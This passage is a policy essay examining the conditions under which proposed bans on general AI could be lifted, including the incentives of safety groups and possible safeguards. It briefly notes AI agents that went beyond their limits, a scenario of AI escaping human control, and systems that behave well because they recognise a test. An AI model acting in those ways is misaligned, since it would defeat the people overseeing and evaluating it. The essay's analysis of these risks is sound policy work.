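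Because they worried about the climate, those two could accept reactors without deciding they had been wrong about safety. A group that works only on AI may have no second cause that would let it do the same. It might change its mind if, say, a pandemic were spreading and general AI offered the best hope of a cure. Otherwise, to change its mind it would have to conclude that its central fear was mistaken, which anti-nuclear groups hardly ever did. But if general AI is as dangerous as these groups fear, by being just as stubborn they could keep a necessary law in place against companies with far more money.

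## What AI safety groups say would end a restriction

No country has a lasting legal restriction on general AI, so we can't yet observe whether an AI safety group would give one up. But several groups have stated conditions for ending the ban they want, and some have already changed what they ask for. California's unmet waste condition raises three questions about each AI proposal: who decides that a condition is met, whether anyone could gather the evidence during the ban, and whether the group itself could keep the condition from being met.

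### Four proposals

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Superintelligence, a step beyond general AI, is a system that can outperform all humans at most intellectual work. The signatories want its development prohibited until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control.

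The statement names no one to judge whether either condition has been met, and its signatories disagree about what it calls for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", according to FLI's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used the term "moratorium".

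The signatories could also help keep the first condition from being met. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists alive, and few people would call a consensus broad if those two rejected it. Scientific consensus ought to work this way, but it means that some of the people asking for the ban would also help determine whether it ends.

Public buy-in is easier to measure and to influence. In FLI's own poll, 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe, and 5% supported unregulated development. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, used the second figure to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% includes everyone who gave any other answer. In February 2026, FLI launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. It is entitled to campaign, but it would be a poor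 judge of whether the public had been persuaded.

In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains why he signed the statement. A reader of the post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions. Cars and mobile phones have plenty of public support today, but people came to support them by using them, which a ban on development would rule out.

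PauseAI, a network of protest groups, would stop AI development at a lower level of capability and require more before it resumed. In October 2024 it proposed a treaty against training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless "their safety can be guaranteed" (PauseAI, 2024). An international agency would approve training runs, and any system would also need strong democratic control. PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever find a way to make such systems safe, and says that in that case the world should never train them. This is more candid than the Sierra Club's "pending" of 1974, because PauseAI says in advance that the pause could be permanent. But engineers can't guarantee the safety of even a bridge, so an agency that took "guaranteed" literally would never approve a training run.

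*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group whose leaders wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Countries would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations (FLOP) and restrict research that makes training more efficient. The ban would have no end date and could last for decades.

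Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restriction. Research on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, should have a "years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems". They also want a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project that the whole world can monitor. Governments could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. All of these conditions are in the commentary, and the treaty's articles contain none.

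Under the articles, the decision to relax the ban would belong to an Executive Council formed by the United States and China. The Council could act only by consensus, so either country could keep the ban in place. MIRI would have no vote. The head of the treaty's technical body could tighten the limits immediately for thirty days if waiting posed a security risk, but loosening them would normally require the slower procedure. A review conference would meet every three years. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

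This arrangement moves the danger of goal displacement from the campaigners to the officials. The technical body would have divisions for tracking chips, inspecting data centres and controlling research. Their staff would all owe their jobs to the ban, and would also write the reports on whether it was still needed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds that the book behind the treaty makes a detailed case that superintelligence would be catastrophic, but argues far less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that it has to come now.

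*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how a restriction could end. Anthony Aguirre, who runs FLI but wrote the essay in his own name, proposes an international cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and a limit on how fast AI systems may run. An international agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, or raise it if that were safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". Below the cap, a company could build general AI if regulators approved its safety plan and the company then showed that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. Aguirre wants such guarantees to include a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure.

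Aguirre also says the first stage of his plan could end for a reason unrelated to safety. The United States would start with a pause of its own and tell other countries that it might end the pause if they refused to join. A country would therefore be unlikely to hold itself back forever for nothing. In *The choice before us*, the last chapter of Keep the Future Human, he adds that going further should also follow "a meaningful global dialogue", which is about as hard to check as public buy-in.

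| Proposal | Condition for lifting | Who decides | Could evidence meet it during the ban? | Could the group block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Nobody named | Only indirectly, from weaker systems | Partly, because leading scientists signed it |
| PauseAI | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | An international agency | Not if "guaranteed" is taken literally | Only by lobbying |
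| MIRI's draft treaty | Years of success in alignment, consensus, a monitored project | The United States and China | Partly, on models below the limit | Only by persuading one of the two |
| Aguirre | Safety guarantees close to proof | An international agency and its members | Possibly, if such proofs exist | Only by lobbying |

None of the four gives a number for the risk the world should accept before superintelligence development goes ahead. Scher and colleagues say repeatedly that a 10% chance of extinction is too high, but they don't say whether 1% or 0.01% would be low enough. Without a figure, two people could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to lift the ban.

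### Gathering evidence under a ban

Tegmark defended the Statement in late 2025 against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who drafted much of the US government's AI plan, in a debate on The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Tegmark wanted AI to be regulated like medicine. A company would show independent experts with no financial stake that its system's benefits outweighed the harms, and the government would approve the system or tell the company to try again.

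This would answer the question of who decides, but the comparison with medicine works against a ban on development. Drug regulators forbid companies to sell an untested drug. They let companies make it and try it on volunteers, a few at first and then thousands, so the evidence arrives while the restriction holds. The Statement would prohibit developing superintelligence at all. (Tegmark also said that thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 worldwide, with very few in the United States because the regulator there had not approved the drug, which would have made his point better.)

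Ball objected that researchers can't learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it in a controlled setting. Allowing only one officially approved group to do that would give it a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, which he also considers dangerous. Elsewhere he said he would have kept quiet about a statement that simply rejected superintelligence forever, but a ban "until proven safe" worried him because he couldn't see how the research would proceed.

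MIRI's draft partly addresses this objection. Researchers could keep studying existing models and train new ones up to the limit, so they could build a record of solving alignment problems. But Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in more advanced systems, where humanity might not recover from a failure. If they are right, ten years of success with smaller models wouldn't show that researchers could solve the harder problems, and a cautious government could always say so. Their monitored project would test this, but they list its creation among the conditions for ending the ban. It would be better to treat the project as a stage between the ban and its end, with its own test for when that stage could begin.

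Aguirre prefers mathematical proof, which wouldn't require running a dangerous system. So far, mathematicians can prove simple properties of short programs before anyone runs them. He hopes that AI will help extend the method, but he also describes superintelligence as "inherently uncontrollable", at least as companies now pursue it. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe and thinks that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A ban that used his less demanding standard would have a better chance of ending.

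### Have the groups revised anything?

In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking AI companies for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter asked them to use the pause to agree on safety rules that outside experts would check. None of them paused, and by 2024 several were selling systems that outperformed GPT-4.

The letter's organisers did not conclude that the danger had passed. Tegmark told *The Guardian* in September 2023 that executives had privately wanted to pause but that no company could do so alone. He turned to asking governments for regulation, which was a reasonable response to the companies' refusal. The letter hadn't predicted that the next model would cause a disaster, so the lack of one was only weak evidence against the letter's case. An early treaty proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*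 (2023), kept the same kind of condition, restricting the most powerful systems until "experts and policymakers are confident" about them.

FLI's position has changed since then. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cap Aguirre proposed in 2025 is about fifty times that. The Statement of the same year dropped GPT-4 as a reference point and addressed only superintelligence. Perhaps the people at FLI learned that systems somewhat beyond GPT-4 were tolerable, or perhaps they chose a demand that more people would sign. Mowshowitz's account gives some support to the second explanation. He declined to sign the 2023 letter but was at first glad that it existed. He now calls that a mistake, because opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone worried about advanced AI.

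MIRI's draft would stop new training at about GPT-4's level, the same level set in the 2023 letter, despite more than two years of experience with stronger systems. Its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is only a twentieth of what GPT-4 used, but Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, matching GPT-4 in November 2025, 32 months after its release, would take about a nineteenth of the original computation, or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues keep the limit low because, they argue, nobody knows where the danger begins and setting it too high could be fatal, a reason that would apply equally well after ten more years.

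MIRI has changed its mind about large questions. It was founded in 2000 to build superintelligence, but within a few years its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that building it carelessly would be catastrophic. In 2020 MIRI admitted that its main research programme had made too little progress, and in 2024 it shifted its effort to public argument and policy. Few anti-nuclear groups have been so open about failure. But each of these changes left MIRI more worried, so they don't show how it would respond to reassuring evidence.

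A better example of revision in the unwelcome direction is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may escape human control within a few years. In late 2025 he said publicly that progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and moved his forecast to around 2030. This made his warning less urgent and gave critics a reason to mock it. He changed only the timing, though, and was no less worried about what would happen when such systems arrived.

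### The biology trial

The nearest thing so far to a safety study with a reassuring result is a randomised trial in biology, which the research organisation Active Site published in February 2026. Many AI safety groups warn that chatbots could help untrained people make a dangerous virus, and AI models do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The trial tested whether that knowledge helps in a real laboratory. The 153 participants, all novices, attempted tasks resembling the work needed to rebuild a virus from genetic material. Half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

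Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A group that had claimed the chatbots of 2025 turned beginners into competent virologists should have lowered its estimate of how much the chatbots helped.

In the trial, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results gave an estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. So few people finished the main sequence that a trial of this size would miss even a doubling of the success rate about seven times in ten. The trial also tested novices, so it can't show what AI does for a trained biologist.

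Groups that stress biological risk can fairly reply that the models were already out of date when the results appeared. But they could say this after every trial, because a laboratory study takes months to run and publish, and companies release new models in the meantime. If a group always gives this reply, no trial can ever count against its position. The group could avoid this by stating beforehand which result, with which models, would lead it to drop the claim. The same applies to companies that would cite the trial as reassurance about models it never tested.

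### Money and careers

AI safety groups depend on fewer donors than Greenpeace or the Sierra Club does. Their largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2021, FLI received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In December 2025, three months after the book came out, MIRI began its first public fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. A fund supported largely by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, promised to match the first $1.6 million.

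A group with one very large donor can lose its funding if that donor changes his mind, but it can also change position after a single conversation with him. It doesn't have to fear losing thousands of small supporters, as an environmental group might. FLI may be freer still, since a gift that large could pay its staff of about 35 for many years whatever they said about AI. Some of the donors' interests also count against a ban. Tallinn, who helped to found FLI, led an early round of investment in Anthropic, and a strict ban would reduce that company's value.

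The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put the critics' charge bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), writing that AI risk experts "are paid to be doomers". His firm invests in AI companies, so he has a financial interest in optimism about AI. The usual reply to the charge is that people with these skills could earn far more by building AI, which is plainly true of technical staff. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.) His refusal is strong evidence about his own motives, but it doesn't show how a policy group with no shares to lose would behave.

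Careers may matter more than donations. MATS, a 12-week training programme, reports that 80% of its former participants now work in AI safety, according to The Cognitive Revolution. Someone who enters the field at 24 makes friends there and learns skills that are worth most while people think AI is dangerous. Many of these jobs are inside AI companies, and several of the programme's mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A ban on general AI would threaten the jobs inside AI companies, but nearly all AI safety jobs would be at risk if people stopped worrying about AI. People in the field therefore have a career interest in continued concern about the danger, but only some of them have one in a particular restriction.

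People can also leave their organizations. Matthew Barnett worked at Epoch AI, which received money from Open Philanthropy, and in 2025 he co-founded a company that aims to automate human work. His new job gives him an interest in opposing a pause, but he already held much of that view in 2023, when he wrote an essay warning that a pause could become permanent.

### When the industry asks to slow down

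Reactor manufacturers didn't ask governments to slow them down, but some AI companies have. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. Their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the safety groups as outsiders who don't understand the technology. It may also serve the companies, because a general slowdown hurts the leading companies less than those trying to catch up.

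Companies' promises have been less durable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Executives had already told Tegmark in 2023 that no company could stop alone.

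OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In late September it paused training of its latest models after its agents had again gone beyond their limits. It will resume when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI chose that condition and will decide when it is met, though it has billions of dollars at stake. A safety group deciding when to end its own ban would also be judging its own condition, but with less money at stake.

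Voluntary promises about AI have so far weakened under competition, while legal restrictions on nuclear power lasted for decades. A group that wants limits to last therefore has good reason to prefer a law. But the features that protect a law from competitive pressure, such as MIRI's requirement that two rival governments agree before it is loosened, would also make the law harder to revise in response to new evidence.

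### Safeguards and how they could fail

The most useful safeguard would be a written test with a judge who has no stake in the result. Ball pointed out that aviation regulators check claims about an aircraft's parts, such as what the turbine blades are made of, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that it will never crash. A law on general AI could similarly require, for instance, that inspectors find planted faults in a model's goals at a stated rate, or that a monitored system fail to escape a test environment in a stated number of attempts. The legislature would name the judges and set a date for their ruling.

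The deadline matters because judges can fail to decide, as the NRC's commissioners did over Yucca Mountain. A law could require a new vote if no ruling arrived in time. The most likely failure is that the test measures the wrong thing. A system might behave well because it recognised the test, or a new method of building AI might make the test irrelevant within a year. Independent judges would also be hard to find, because most people who understand these systems work for AI companies or for organisations funded by the same few donors. A group that disliked the result could also say that the test had always been too easy. That complaint would damage the group's credibility only if it had publicly endorsed the test in advance.

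Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* proposes an alternative in which countries would pause only after government AI safety institutes found that the risks had become unacceptable. Since the institutes would need a standard for starting the pause, they could use the same standard for ending it. The danger is that they would recognise unacceptable risks too late, or that their governments would press them not to report such risks.

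Groups could also publish dated forecasts. Suppose a group thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will soon make novices dangerous in the laboratory. It announces that a new trial has a 60% chance of finding a clear effect if this claim is true, and a 10% chance if it is false. If the trial finds no clear effect, the group should lower its estimate from 50% to about 31%. (The chance of finding no clear effect is 40% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, so the new estimate is 40/(40 + 90).) Outsiders could then check whether the group had lowered its estimate. This is easier for a group to accept than a test it could fail outright, because no single result would have to settle the question.

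Forecasts are most likely to fail by being too safe or too vague. A group could predict that AI will "increase risks" in 2028 and be right whatever happened. No one can score a forecast of extinction, because no one would be left to score it, so the group would have to choose earlier signs and admit that their absence counted against it. Publishing a forecast can also invite ridicule. Kokotajlo published a date and revised it openly, and people who had never published one made fun of him.

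The third safeguard is to disclose income tied to the restriction. Environmental groups rarely report how much each campaign raises, but AI safety groups are young enough to start doing so. Each could publish the share of its income that came from grants and appeals for winning or defending a ban, and tell legislators that figure whenever it advised them on lifting one. Companies that testified against the ban could state how much they expected to gain from its removal.

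Groups could easily understate their dependence in such figures. Suppose a group has an income of $10 million, of which $1 million is labelled for defending the ban and the rest is general support from two donors who care about little else. It could truthfully report 10% when its real dependence was close to 100%. To reveal that dependence, the group would have to name its largest donors and say what they want, which some donors would refuse to allow. Disclosure would also miss people who defend a restriction without being paid, and in the Sierra Club the volunteers pressed hardest.
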